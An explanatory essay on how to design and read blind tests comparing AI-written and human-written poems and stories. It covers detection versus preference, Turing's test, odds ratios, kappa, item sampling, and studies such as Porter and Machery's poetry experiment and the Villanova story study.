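# How to test whether AI creative work has surpassed human work

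## What would it mean for AI work to be better than human work?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write poems and stories, and related systems make images and music. Researchers compare this work with human work by presenting both to readers, viewers or listeners and recording their responses. The headline of Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (August 2026) generalizes from a single experiment. Deena Skolnick Weisberg, a psychologist who co-wrote the study, believes AI systems can already produce short stories at least as good as human ones, if not better, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026).

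*Bot or not* is a study by Sydney Sears and Weisberg of Villanova University. In it, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Il Foglio reports that readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent more engaging. Another 905 people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick out the human author. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and they were right about 40 per cent of the time in one experiment and 52 per cent in the other.

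"AI now writes better than people" is a broad claim. Anyone who makes it has to specify what "better" means, which people the AI outperforms, whether the work is a page or a novel, and how much help the AI had.

### Detection, preference and quality

Tests of creative work measure up to three things. Detection is guessing whether a person or an AI made a work. Preference is which work a judge likes more or would choose. Quality is how good a work is by some standard other than one judge's immediate liking, for instance whether it repays a second reading. (Philosophers dispute whether any such standard exists apart from what people prefer.)

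An invented case shows how far the answers can come apart. Suppose a chatbot receives a request for a short poem about a mother who has died, and returns this:

> The kettle hums, the window glows,
> Your apron keeps the scent of bread,
> And love, like slow December snows,
> Lies soft on all we left unsaid.

Suppose a hundred readers compare an AI quatrain that likens love to snowfall with a human poem on the same subject, eight unrhymed lines about emptying a mother's freezer and finding tubs of soup with dates in her handwriting. Eighty readers correctly identify the quatrain as AI work because its metre is perfectly regular and its snow imagery is predictable. Sixty-five still prefer it because it is musical and they understood it at once. Three poetry editors then spend a week with both poems. They have seen love compared to snowfall in hundreds of submissions, they keep thinking about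 the soup, and they agree that the human poem is better. The AI poem has failed to pass as human, and the editors judged it the weaker poem, even though most readers preferred it.

Other combinations are just as possible. For example, a machine might write a poem so odd in form that every reader can tell a machine wrote it and most dislike it, while the editors think it is the best poem they have read all year.

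In actual studies, too, whether people can tell AI work from human work does not always match whether they rate the two differently. Readers in *Bot or not* could not reliably pick out the human author, yet the average ratings of the two groups of stories differed. *A moral Turing test*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, found roughly the reverse, though it tested short justifications for moral and non-moral choices, not creative work. Participants told human from AI justifications more often than chance, but less than 75 per cent of the time, and overall did not agree with one kind more than the other.

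The wording of a questionnaire can hide the difference between preference and quality. Sears and Weisberg asked for ratings of quality, but a score that a reader gives after reading one story once is probably closer to a measure of how much they liked it. Other studies test something narrower. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident on a bus in ninety-nine styles. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model that was state of the art when they began in 2024, rewrite the incident in thirty of those styles. Readers who did not know who had written each version then chose the one that better matched the style, and picked GPT-4's 55.3 per cent of the time. That figure measures success at matching a style, so it does not show that GPT-4 wrote better than Queneau. Haverals and Martin state outright that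 they were not asking which version is "better".

### Turing's game and its limits

Detection became the default question largely because of the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered whether machines can think. He thought it absurd to answer by looking at how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", since that would require a survey "such as a Gallup poll". He replaced the question with one about a party game, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the place of one of them. In the modern version, the Turing test, a machine passes if a judge cannot reliably tell it from a person.

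Researchers have since adapted the Turing test to creative work. In *Once Upon a Time There Was a LLM*, Doukeris, Preuss and Barbero used it as the model for a study of stories in text-based video games, though they also looked at which stories players preferred. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* reviews a sizeable literature on whether people can tell human from AI material, including images, videos, texts and creative work. People could tell the difference with early systems, but with newer ones they often do no better than chance, sometimes while feeling certain of their answers.

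People still focus on whether readers can detect AI writing, even when the main finding is about ratings. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, remarked that the Villanova paper's title, a question about whether people can tell the difference, shows what the researchers were really trying to test. Marketplace's December 2026 radio item, *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?*, reported both that people are not great at telling the difference and that they might be quite happy with machine prose.

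A detection test cannot show that AI work is better than human work, because the machine succeeds when judges can do no better than guess. Guessing shows at most that the two kinds of work look alike in the features the judges used as clues. Accuracy below 50 per cent is not evidence of superiority either. If the 40 per cent accuracy in one of the Villanova experiments is more than noise, those readers did perceive a difference between the stories but attributed them to the wrong authors. That would be evidence of what readers expect of a human writer, but it would not show which story was better.

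A worse problem is that the test rewards programs for imitating human weaknesses. In 1991 the first Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on Turing's idea, went to a program that succeeded partly by faking typing errors. The test can also penalize superhuman ability. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, would do badly in an imitation game against a grandmaster if it played at full strength, because its moves would soon reveal that it was a program. Nobody thinks this makes it worse at chess. Similarly, readers would have little doubt that an AI wrote a long poem that also made sense when read backwards, in two languages, but the poem might still be marvelous.

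### Better than which humans?

AI work can be compared with the work of an average person, a working professional or the best living artist, or with the best work ever made. Surpassing each of these is a different achievement, so anyone who claims that AI work is better than human work has to say which human work they mean.

Appel, Malecki and colleagues, in *I ChatGPT*, asked whether AI stories are more absorbing and entertaining than stories by "human beings", a phrase that covers everyone from schoolchildren to great novelists. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence compared AI with professionals. In his test, reported in PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, readers rated eight very short fantasy stories, some by AI and some by award-winning authors, and guessed whether each was by AI or a human. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*,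 chose a more renowned writer, comparing two ChatGPT-4o stories with one by the novelist Alberto Moravia, but had only 20 readers. A comparison with one Moravia story still doesn't test AI against the best work ever made, or even against Moravia's best.

Beating the average person shows little because the average person does not practise the art. Most adults have not written a short story since school. Home computers could beat casual chess players decades ago, but this revealed little about the limits of human chess. Readers also do not spend their time on average work. The literature they value comes from a small number of exceptional writers, whose ability an average does not reflect.

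AI stories can be better than human stories on average even when the best stories are human. Suppose ten human stories deserve 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 8 and 9 out of ten, and ten AI stories all deserve 6. The AI stories average 6 and the human stories average 5. If judges compare random pairs of one human and one AI story and always choose the better one, the AI wins 80 per cent of the time. Yet the two best stories are both human, and each deserves at least two points more than any AI story.

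Researchers who define levels of general AI have faced the same issue. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed its Levels of AGI framework, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls a first step towards measuring artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of task. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the thresholds as the 50th percentile of skilled adults for "competent", the 90th for "expert" and the 99th for "virtuoso". "Superhuman" means outperforming 100 per cent of humans. The comparison with skilled adults matters because the 50th percentile of people who write poetry seriously is far above the 50th percentile of everybody. The top threshold is so strict that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, rates only as a virtuoso, while Stockfish counts as superhuman.

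Definitions of human-level AI differ in which humans they use for comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses roughly the median person and reserves "superintelligence" for systems far beyond that. The median may be an adequate standard for judging whether a machine is broadly as capable as people, but exceeding it is not enough to make a machine superhuman in an art. If one living poet can still write a better elegy than the machine, the machine has not surpassed what humans can do.

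A claim that AI poetry is superhuman has to hold against both the best living poet and the best poems ever written. Past chess champions cannot play another game, but readers can still choose Emily Dickinson over a living poet, and the best living poet might be working in a thin period. The two comparisons need different tests. A living poet can work to the same subject, length and deadline as the AI. The best poems ever written already exist, and generations of readers have picked them out from an enormous number of lesser ones.

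### A piece, a long work, a whole output, a new style

The scope of the claim matters as much as the human work used for comparison. Lawrence's stories were about 350 words each, and a 100,000-word novel is nearly 300 times as long. A novelist has to keep characters consistent and make early events matter in later chapters, skills that a story of a page or so hardly tests.

Comparing individual works can miss flaws in a body of work. Suppose a model writes a hundred poems, and each is judged better than a human poem, but all hundred end on the same consoling image. Judges who see one pair at a time would not notice the repetition.

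Inventing a style is yet another ability. GPT-4 received a plain version of the bus incident and an instruction to rewrite it in a particular style, such as science fiction. But Queneau came up with both the idea of telling one dull anecdote ninety-nine ways and the list of styles. A model could match every one of them without showing that it could have thought of the book.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever claims human-level AI has usually chosen the set. This applies to the popular view that a system is already human-level if it writes better than the average person. A finding that AI writes better very short fantasy stories than humans can still be true, but it covers only stories of that kind.

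### Prompting, fine-tuning and unselected output

"AI" also needs to be defined, because the same model can produce very different work depending on how people use it. A language model learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word, then writes one word at a time. Prompting means getting work from it using only instructions and examples. Appel and Messingschlager, in *Generative artificial intelligence*, give the example of asking for a short story with lots of suspense, then asking for a more tragic ending. A prompt can be one line or several pages. A person can also write with the model, in which case the result is not the model's work alone. Asano and Bastos, in *How Creative is AI writing?*, studied both AI-generated and jointly written Japanese fiction and had 58 people with creative-writing backgrounds rank the endings of 25 stories.

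In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model again on chosen texts, such as all of one author's books. This changes the model itself, while a prompt does not. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested both methods in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, and whether AI beat trained writers depended on which method they used. According to UMSI News' *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), writing experts preferred the human work when the AI had only simple instructions, although many everyday readers already preferred the AI's. Once the AI had trained on real authors' books, even the experts often chose its writing.

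The description should also include the model's version. The abstract of *Bot or not* names only ChatGPT, which has run on many different models since its release in 2022.

Unselected output is AI work that researchers use as the model produced it, without anyone picking the best of several attempts. Haverals and Martin used GPT-4's output this way, removing only obvious debris, such as a line announcing the rewritten version. If someone had generated fifty versions of each passage and kept the best, the result would partly reflect that person's taste. Such selection is legitimate, since human poets also throw away drafts and editors reject most of what they receive. But if a test compares a model's first attempt with a published poem, only the human work has been through selection. Using the best of fifty AI attempts instead would measure the combined work of a model and an editor.

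## How does a blind comparison work, and how should its numbers be read?

In a blind comparison, judges assess works without knowing whether a person or an AI made them. A simple example is "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?", a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson that The New York Times published on 9 March 2026. Readers saw five pairs of short passages, one by a well-known author and one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and picked the passage they liked better in each pair. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, who cite the quiz to support their own findings, more than 86,000 people took part and 54 per cent preferred the AI text.

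### Choosing and hiding the texts

Roose and Thompson let the AI choose the human works. They asked it to pick a good published passage and write a version of it "using its own voice", according to Tures in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*. Claude picked passages by Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin, Carl Sagan, Hilary Mantel and Elizabeth Bishop. All five writers are celebrated, but a good editor might have picked different extracts. The blogger mleddy (2026) complained in *AI or Humans?* that some of the extracts were not especially good.

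Designers can commission new human work instead. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, with no time limit. Because the passages were new, readers couldn't recognize them and models couldn't have been trained on them. But Wageman argues in *AI and beauty* that people probably write worse when imitating another author than in their own voice.

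The model and the human writers should work from the same brief. When Chakrabarty and colleagues tested prompting, both sides received 20 extracts by an author, a description of that author's style and a detailed outline of the content. In the quiz, Claude worked from the finished human passage, according to the blog post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, whereas McCarthy and the others had not written theirs for a contest. Testers should also report how many versions the model wrote and whether anyone chose among them.

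The two texts in a pair should match in subject and length, or judges may be choosing between topics. The same blog post reprints all ten passages and gives how readers were split when it was written. The word counts below come from those reprints.

| Genre | Human passage | Claude's passage | Words (human / Claude) | Share choosing Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary fiction | McCarthy, *Blood Meridian*: a speech on the permanence of war | A boy asks his grandfather about a roofless church | 50 / 58 | 50% |
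| Fantasy | Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea*: magic and the balance of the world | Healers on the hidden costs of a cure | 67 / 74 | 49% |
| Science writing | Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World*: science as a source of spirituality | Human bodies as matter from dying stars | 55 / 65 | 65% |
| Historical fiction | Mantel, *Wolf Hall*: the power of concealment | A man who writes letters with several meanings | 56 / 69 | 44% |
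| Poetry | Bishop, "The Fish": a huge fish that does not fight | Two people find and bury an owl | 55 / 69 | 48% |

Claude's passage is longer in every pair, by 18 per cent overall. That may have made no difference, but it would have been easy to fix. The subjects match only loosely, so someone who prefers the boy and the ruined church to the speech about war may simply like the gentler subject. The human passages are also extracts, taken from a poem or from a work hundreds of pages long, while Claude wrote each of its passages to stand alone.

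Deleting the author's name isn't always enough to hide who wrote a passage. As mleddy pointed out, any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognize one of the passages at once. Judges can also try to guess which passage is human. Wageman, an English teacher, liked the church passage better but clicked on McCarthy's, having correctly guessed that it was the human one. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read argues that such silent guessing drives many of the choices in these tests.

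The designer should also randomize the order in which the texts appear. Suppose the AI passage always comes second, and one reader in twelve cannot decide and picks the second by default. If everyone else splits evenly, the AI gets 54 per cent of the choices. Chakrabarty and colleagues guarded against this by shuffling the order of the pairs and the left and right positions on every trial.

The last decision is whether to ask judges for a choice or a rating. A forced choice, in which the judge must pick one of two works, is quick and avoids the problem that one reader's 7 out of 10 is another reader's 5. But it counts a slight preference the same as a strong one, and a reader who dislikes both works still has to pick one. In *I might not be human, after all* (2026), the blogger Ludditus reports choosing Claude's text five times out of five while finding both the human and the AI passages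 artificial and pretentious. Ratings can record that reaction. In the Mark Lawrence test that PC Gamer covered, a reader who disliked all eight stories could give them all low marks.

The wording of the question also affects what a comparison measures. The quiz's headline was about who writes better, but its instructions, as mleddy quotes them, were to choose "the sample you like better", so the answers measure preference. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked their readers two separate questions. For quality, readers saw only the human and AI passages and chose the one that was better written overall. For style, they also saw a passage by the original author and chose the one that better captured that author's voice. Readers had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, which probably discouraged careless answers.

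### Win rates and odds ratios

The simplest summary of a forced-choice test is the win rate, the share of choices that go to the AI. A win rate of 50 per cent means that judges as a group prefer neither the AI work nor the human work.

Chakrabarty and colleagues do not say whether the quiz's 54 per cent is a win rate, meaning Claude's share of all the choices, or the share of readers who chose Claude in most of the five pairs. The difference matters because if every choice had a 52 per cent chance of going to Claude, about 54 per cent of readers would pick Claude at least three times out of five. The calculations below treat 54 per cent as a win rate, which is the more favourable reading for the AI.

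Academic papers often report odds ratios instead. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a win rate of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, and its meaning depends on which two sets the researchers used. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text. In a forced choice these are mirror images of each other. If the win rate is p, the odds of choosing the AI text are p/(1−p) and the odds of choosing the human text are (1−p)/p. Dividing the first expression by the second gives

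OR = (p/(1−p))²

and solving for p gives

p = √OR / (1 + √OR).

Squaring the odds makes preferences look much stronger than they are. When expert judges compared the style of fine-tuned AI passages with that of human ones, the odds ratio was 8.16. The square root of 8.16 is about 2.86, and 2.86 divided by 3.86 is 0.74, so the experts chose the AI passage about three times in four. Misreading the ratio as odds of eight to one would give a win rate of 89 per cent. Chakrabarty and colleagues publish the predicted probabilities for their fine-tuned models, and the formula reproduces all four.

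| Judges and question | Odds ratio | Win rate from the formula | Published probability | Mistaken reading as plain odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judges, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.74 | 89% |
| Ordinary readers, style | 16.65 | 80% | 0.80 | 94% |
| Expert judges, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.58 | 65% |
| Ordinary readers, quality | 5.42 | 70% | 0.70 | 84% |

The paper's wording can lead readers into this mistake. When expert judges compared prompted AI text with human passages, the odds ratios were 0.16 and 0.13, which the paper describes as six- to eight-fold preferences for the human passages. These ratios correspond to AI win rates of 29 and 27 per cent, so the experts chose the human passage between two and a half and three times as often as the AI one, which is still a clear preference.

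On the same scale, the newspaper quiz's 54 per cent would be an odds ratio of 1.38. The square-root formula gives a win rate only for ratios built in this way. It does not work for the odds ratios some researchers use to compare two conditions, such as how often judges choose a text with and without an AI label.

### Agreement between judges

A win rate of 60 per cent could mean that every judge favours the AI in six pairs out of ten, and that they all agree on which six. It could also mean that the judges hardly ever agree and merely lean the same way on average. Kappa distinguishes these cases. It compares how often two judges of the same pair make the same choice with how often they would do so by chance:

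kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When choices split evenly, two judges agree half the time by chance. If they agree 70 per cent of the time, kappa is 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, kappa for the quality of prompted AI text was 0.41 among expert judges. Among ordinary readers it was 0.08, so knowing one reader's choice was almost no help in predicting another's.

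A win rate can be meaningful even when kappa is low. If every reader had a 57 per cent chance of choosing the AI text in any pair, kappa would be zero, but the overall preference for AI text would still be real. When kappa is low, though, a single reader's verdict on a pair is weak evidence.

Kappa also contains some information that is easy to overlook. In a choice between AI and human, judges can agree beyond chance only if the split differs from one pair to another. With many pairs, the relationship is approximately

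kappa = s² / (p(1−p)),

where s is the standard deviation of the win rate across pairs, or roughly how far a typical pair lies from the average. For ordinary readers judging the quality of prompted text, kappa was 0.08 and the win rate about 57 per cent, which makes s about 14 percentage points. For fine-tuned text, with a kappa of 0.12 and a win rate of 70 per cent, s comes to about 16 points. So even among readers who hardly agreed with each other, the AI text's appeal varied by around 15 points from pair to pair.

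### Many readers, few works

Variation of that size is the main statistical problem with the newspaper quiz. If 86,000 readers each made five choices, they made 430,000 choices in total. The standard error (the typical size of a chance error) would be 0.5/√430,000, or 0.08 percentage points. By this measure, 54 per cent is more than fifty standard errors above 50, too far for chance to explain.

But this calculation accounts only for chance in which readers took the quiz. Another 86,000 similar readers would probably also lean towards Claude on the same five pairs. The headline was about who writes better in general, so the pairs are a sample too. If the AI's appeal varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error from using only five pairs is 15/√5, or 6.7 points. A result of 54 per cent is then well within one standard error of 50. The 95 per cent confidence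 interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about 35 to 73 per cent, and even ten million readers would not narrow it. With 100 pairs, the standard error would fall to 1.5 points and the interval would be about 51 to 57 per cent, enough to show a small preference for the AI.

The quiz's own splits lead to the same conclusion. Ludditus recorded AI shares of 66, 54, 69, 51 and 48 per cent on 10 March 2026, an average of 57.6. The later figures in the table of passages average 51.2. The standard deviation between pairs is about 9 points in the earlier set and 8 in the later one, giving standard errors of 4.2 and 3.6 points, so neither average is reliably different from 50. (With only five pairs, an observed spread of 8 points is compatible with a true spread of anything from 5 to 23.) The AI's whole lead in the later figures also comes from one pair.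 Without the pair containing the Sagan passage, which readers liked least of the five human ones, the AI's average drops to 48 per cent.

The figure fell from 57.6 to 51.2 although the passages were the same, and a sampling error of a tenth of a point cannot explain a shift of six points. Most likely different kinds of people took the quiz later on, perhaps after following links from arguments about it. These readers came on their own because the headline interested them, and the standard error does not measure how they differ from readers in general.

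Psychologists have known about the problem of too few works for decades. Herbert H. Clark (1973) named it in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, referring to the mistake of testing people on a handful of words and drawing conclusions about language in general. An analysis treats a "fixed effect" as the complete set of interest and a "random effect" as a sample from a larger set. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, showed that ignoring variation in either the people or the materials can seriously bias the results. Wolsiefer explains that findings from an analysis that ignores variation in the materials carry over to new participants only if those participants see exactly the same items.

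Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, give two possible titles for an imaginary brain-scanning paper. One reports that a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". The other reports that it responds more to nouns than to verbs, which is a far bigger claim from the same data. The quiz result can also be reported narrowly, as readers leaning slightly towards Claude's pieces on a church, healers, stars, letters and an owl, or broadly, as readers preferring AI writing.

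Adding participants makes the overstatement worse, because the apparent precision grows while the number of items stays the same. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues with moderate variation between items, a proper analysis cut the apparent strength of the effect by 17 per cent on average with 16 participants and 64 items, and by 67 per cent with 64 participants and 16 items. The newspaper quiz, with 86,000 participants and five items, is an extreme case of having many participants and few items.

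Two remedies work best together. The first is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much readers and works each vary and includes both in the margin of error. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* is a tutorial on using such models to compare average scores in two conditions, which would suit a test that asks for ratings. Forced choices have only two possible outcomes, so they need a logistic version of the model. The second remedy is to use more works without giving each reader more to read. If the newspaper had drawn each reader's five pairs at random from a pool of 1,000, the same 430,000 choices would have given a standard error of about half a point, even with a spread of 15 points between pairs.

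More pairs would not correct a bias in how the designers chose them. If Claude picked a thousand human passages and wrote an answer to each, the results would precisely estimate how Claude does against passages it picks, which may differ from how it does against human writing in general.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used a much stronger design in this respect. Their test of prompting had 150 pairs covering 50 authors, with three expert judges and 19 ordinary readers for each pair. Their test of fine-tuning had 90 pairs but only 30 different AI texts, each compared with three human passages. Their main margins of error allow for each reader making many judgements but not for many readers judging the same pair, so they are probably too narrow. A separate analysis by author partly makes up for this. With expert and ordinary readers pooled, the fine-tuned AI came out ahead on quality for 28 of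 30 authors. If neither side had an advantage, a result this lopsided would occur about once in two million tries, so a few unusual pairs cannot explain it.

### When a test finds no difference

A finding of "no significant difference" between AI and human work means only that the data are compatible with no difference, though readers often take it to mean that the two are equally good. The data may also be compatible with a large difference. A small enough study will nearly always find no significant difference, whatever the true difference is. Suppose 20 readers make one choice each and 11 pick the AI text. That result is not close to significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI text's share runs from about 32 to 77 per cent, so the AI text could lose two times out of three or win three times out of four.

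To argue that two things are equal, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter and then check whether the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, for example, ordinary readers had no significant preference between prompted AI text and human text on style. The odds ratio was 1.06, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.25, which converts to a win rate of 50.7 per cent, with an interval from 48.7 to 52.8. This result would pass if the researchers had set a margin of five points either side of 50, but fail if they had set a margin of two.

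The interval should also be wider, because it leaves out the variation between pairs. Kappa for this question was 0.10, which implies a standard deviation of about 16 points between pairs. Over 150 pairs, this adds a standard error of 1.3 points and widens the interval to roughly 47.5 to 54 per cent. That is still within the five-point margin, so there is decent evidence that the two kinds of text were close to equal on average. Individual pairs were often less even, and readers in a typical pair might have favoured one side by 66 to 34.

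### Which model, and when

Each result also applies only to the model that wrote the texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues took their prompted passages in equal numbers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024. Ordinary readers chose the AI passage for quality between 50 and 62 per cent of the time, depending on the model. So models from the same year, given the same instructions, ranged from level with the human writers to clearly ahead of them. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 but left it out because it followed long instructions poorly. They fine-tuned only GPT-4o, because the developers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not offer fine-tuning at the time, so the fine-tuning results apply to GPT-4o alone.

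A paper's publication date can hide the age of the models it tested. The paper by Chakrabarty and colleagues cites the newspaper quiz of March 2026, but the models it tested are from 2024. The quiz used Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. When the paper describes the quiz as corroborating its findings, it combines results from different model generations and different tasks.

If a model from 2024 lost to human writers, the result is a poor guide to what AI can do now, because its successors may have caught up. If it won a well-designed test, AI could already do that much in 2024, even if a later model writes worse. But a win still depends on who was judging and when, because readers' tastes change. Read expects people to turn against whatever style they come to associate with AI, as some already have with em dashes. If that happens, passages that won in March 2026 could lose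 to the same human passages a few years later.

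## Do ordinary readers prefer AI poems and stories when they do not know the author?

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. The Washington Post, Smithsonian Magazine and Forbes covered it, as Davis noted in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), and all three put the readers' preference for AI verse in the headline. The AI poems came from GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT in 2022 and was already outdated when the paper appeared.

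Porter and Machery took five fairly short poems by each of ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Whitman, Dickinson, Plath and the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. They avoided the best-known poems. They then asked ChatGPT for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five for each poet, without picking the best.

### Why readers were wrong more often than right

In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems in random order, five by one poet and five AI imitations of that poet, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time.

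Readers who saw no difference between the AI and human poems would average five right out of ten, as would someone who called every poem human. Accuracy reliably below half therefore means that readers noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Here, readers judged AI poems to be human about 7 percentage points more often than they did human poems. Reversing every guess would have raised their accuracy from 46.6 to 53.4 per cent.

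Across 16,340 guesses, the shortfall from chance is more than eight standard errors, and it remained when Porter and Machery allowed for variation between poems. But the signal is faint. Readers barely agreed with one another (kappa = 0.005), so any single guess was close to random.

In their explanations, readers wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about human poems than about AI ones, according to a passage of the paper that Davis quotes. Many seem to have mistaken human poems for AI ones because they expected a machine to write confusing verse. The five poems that readers thought least likely to be written by a human were all by real poets, according to Nature Asia's press release on the paper, *人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる* (2024).

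Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found that one of the fifty AI poems is really by Chaucer. When asked for a poem in Chaucer's style, ChatGPT returned lines from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, so readers who correctly called them human were marked wrong. One Byron imitation opens with a famous line of Byron's, and one Dickinson imitation opens with a stanza of Dickinson's. But these three poems cannot explain the result. Each accounts for about 1 per cent of the guesses, so even if every reader had called all three human, accuracy would have dropped only from 50 to 48.5 per cent.

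### A rule that sorts the poems

The AI and human poems are easy to tell apart by their form, although readers did badly at it. Davis found very few forms in the 49 AI poems left after excluding the Chaucer lines. Forty-two consist of four-line stanzas, five are Shakespearean sonnets and two are single couplets. All but two of the 49 alternate stressed and unstressed syllables, and all but six use the simplest rhyme schemes, AABB or ABAB in the four-line stanzas and AA in the couplets. ChatGPT used these forms even when imitating Whitman and Ginsberg, who are famous for long unrhymed lines. One of its Ginsberg imitations praises art as a beacon of hope that "helps us to cope and to cope".

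Davis turned this into a rule. A poem counts as AI work if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB, and as human work otherwise. The rule is right for 87.8 per cent of the AI poems and 88 per cent of the human ones. Five of its six mistakes on human poems are Shakespeare's sonnets, which have the same form as ChatGPT's imitations.

These figures somewhat overstate the rule's accuracy, because Davis wrote it after studying the same poems. He also tried it on an anthology of 702 human poems, and it classified 85 per cent of them correctly. This test is fairer, but it only measures how often the rule mistakes a human poem for an AI one. The rule may still miss new AI poems, because a longer prompt or a later model could easily produce other forms.

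Still, "indistinguishable" in the paper's title applies only to readers who did not know what to look for. About 90 per cent of them read poetry a few times a year or less. Davis expects they would have scored very well if they had first seen five labelled examples of each kind.

Knowing more about poetry probably would not have helped, since the more experienced poetry readers in the sample did no better than the rest. Familiarity with AI writing seems to matter more. In *Bot or not*, the Villanova study of short stories, people who said they knew a lot about AI were better at identifying the human author, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction were not. Appel and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same pattern, as only frequent chatbot users tended to attribute AI stories to AI.

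### Rating the poems

In Porter and Machery's second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems, five human and five AI, on 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. The researchers told one group that all the poems were by humans, told another that all were by AI, and told a third nothing about authorship. Only the third group made a blind comparison, and it also rated the AI poems more favourably, according to Nature Asia.

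With the three groups pooled, the AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale. They scored higher on 13 of the 14 qualities, with no reliable difference in originality.

Ten poems is a small sample, but every AI poem scored higher for overall quality than every human poem. If authorship made no difference, a random shuffle of the ten scores would produce this result only once in 252 times. So Porter and Machery probably didn't just happen to draw five good AI poems and five unappealing human ones from their collection.

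The selection of poems is a bigger problem. Davis points out that, with the possible exception of Chaucer, these poets did not particularly write for a mass audience. He suspects readers would have liked Longfellow, Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker more. The experiment also used either a real poem or an imitation for each of the ten poets, never both, so readers might have compared real Eliot with imitation Byron.

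Famous poems could do badly in blind tests long before AI. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without naming the poets. As Davis recounts, drawing on an essay by George Orwell, the students responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne but gave a good deal of praise to a piece by Alfred Noyes that Orwell thought was bombast. Readers' preference for a ChatGPT poem over a human one in a blind test is therefore weak evidence that it matches the best human work.

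### Stories that scored higher than human ones

*Bot or not* is the largest of the story studies by number of readers. It appeared in the journal Judgment and Decision Making, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). The study's readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher, but Sears and Weisberg told every reader, sometimes falsely, that the story was by a human or by ChatGPT. If AI and human stories carried each label equally often, the labels' effects cancel out in the averages and the comparison is still fair. But every reader had AI in mind while reading, which most people don't when they read a story.

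The study also had only six stories, three by AI and three by humans. Even if authorship made no difference, all three AI stories would outscore all three human ones by chance one time in twenty. The study had 1,498 readers according to the preprint and 1,682 according to press reports of the published version, but that many readers don't make up for so few stories.

Farrell compared Moravia's 1954 story "L'incosciente" with two stories by GPT-4o in a tiny but properly blind test. In January 2025, 20 volunteers read the stories at a public library in Mortara, Italy. The stories were roughly 1,300 to 1,800 words long and marked only with an oval, a hexagon or a star. Farrell did not mention AI, and only one volunteer mentioned it in their comments. Readers scored each story from 0 to 10 for how much they liked it.

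Among the 18 readers who rated all three stories, Moravia's averaged 6.83 and the two AI stories averaged 7.33 and 7.42. With so few readers, each of these gaps is about one standard error or less, so chance could easily have produced them. Farrell also reports that readers preferred the AI stories more often, but this is mostly because there were two of them. Counting ties, the AI stories took 16 of the 22 first places, and they would have taken about 15 if readers had no preference.

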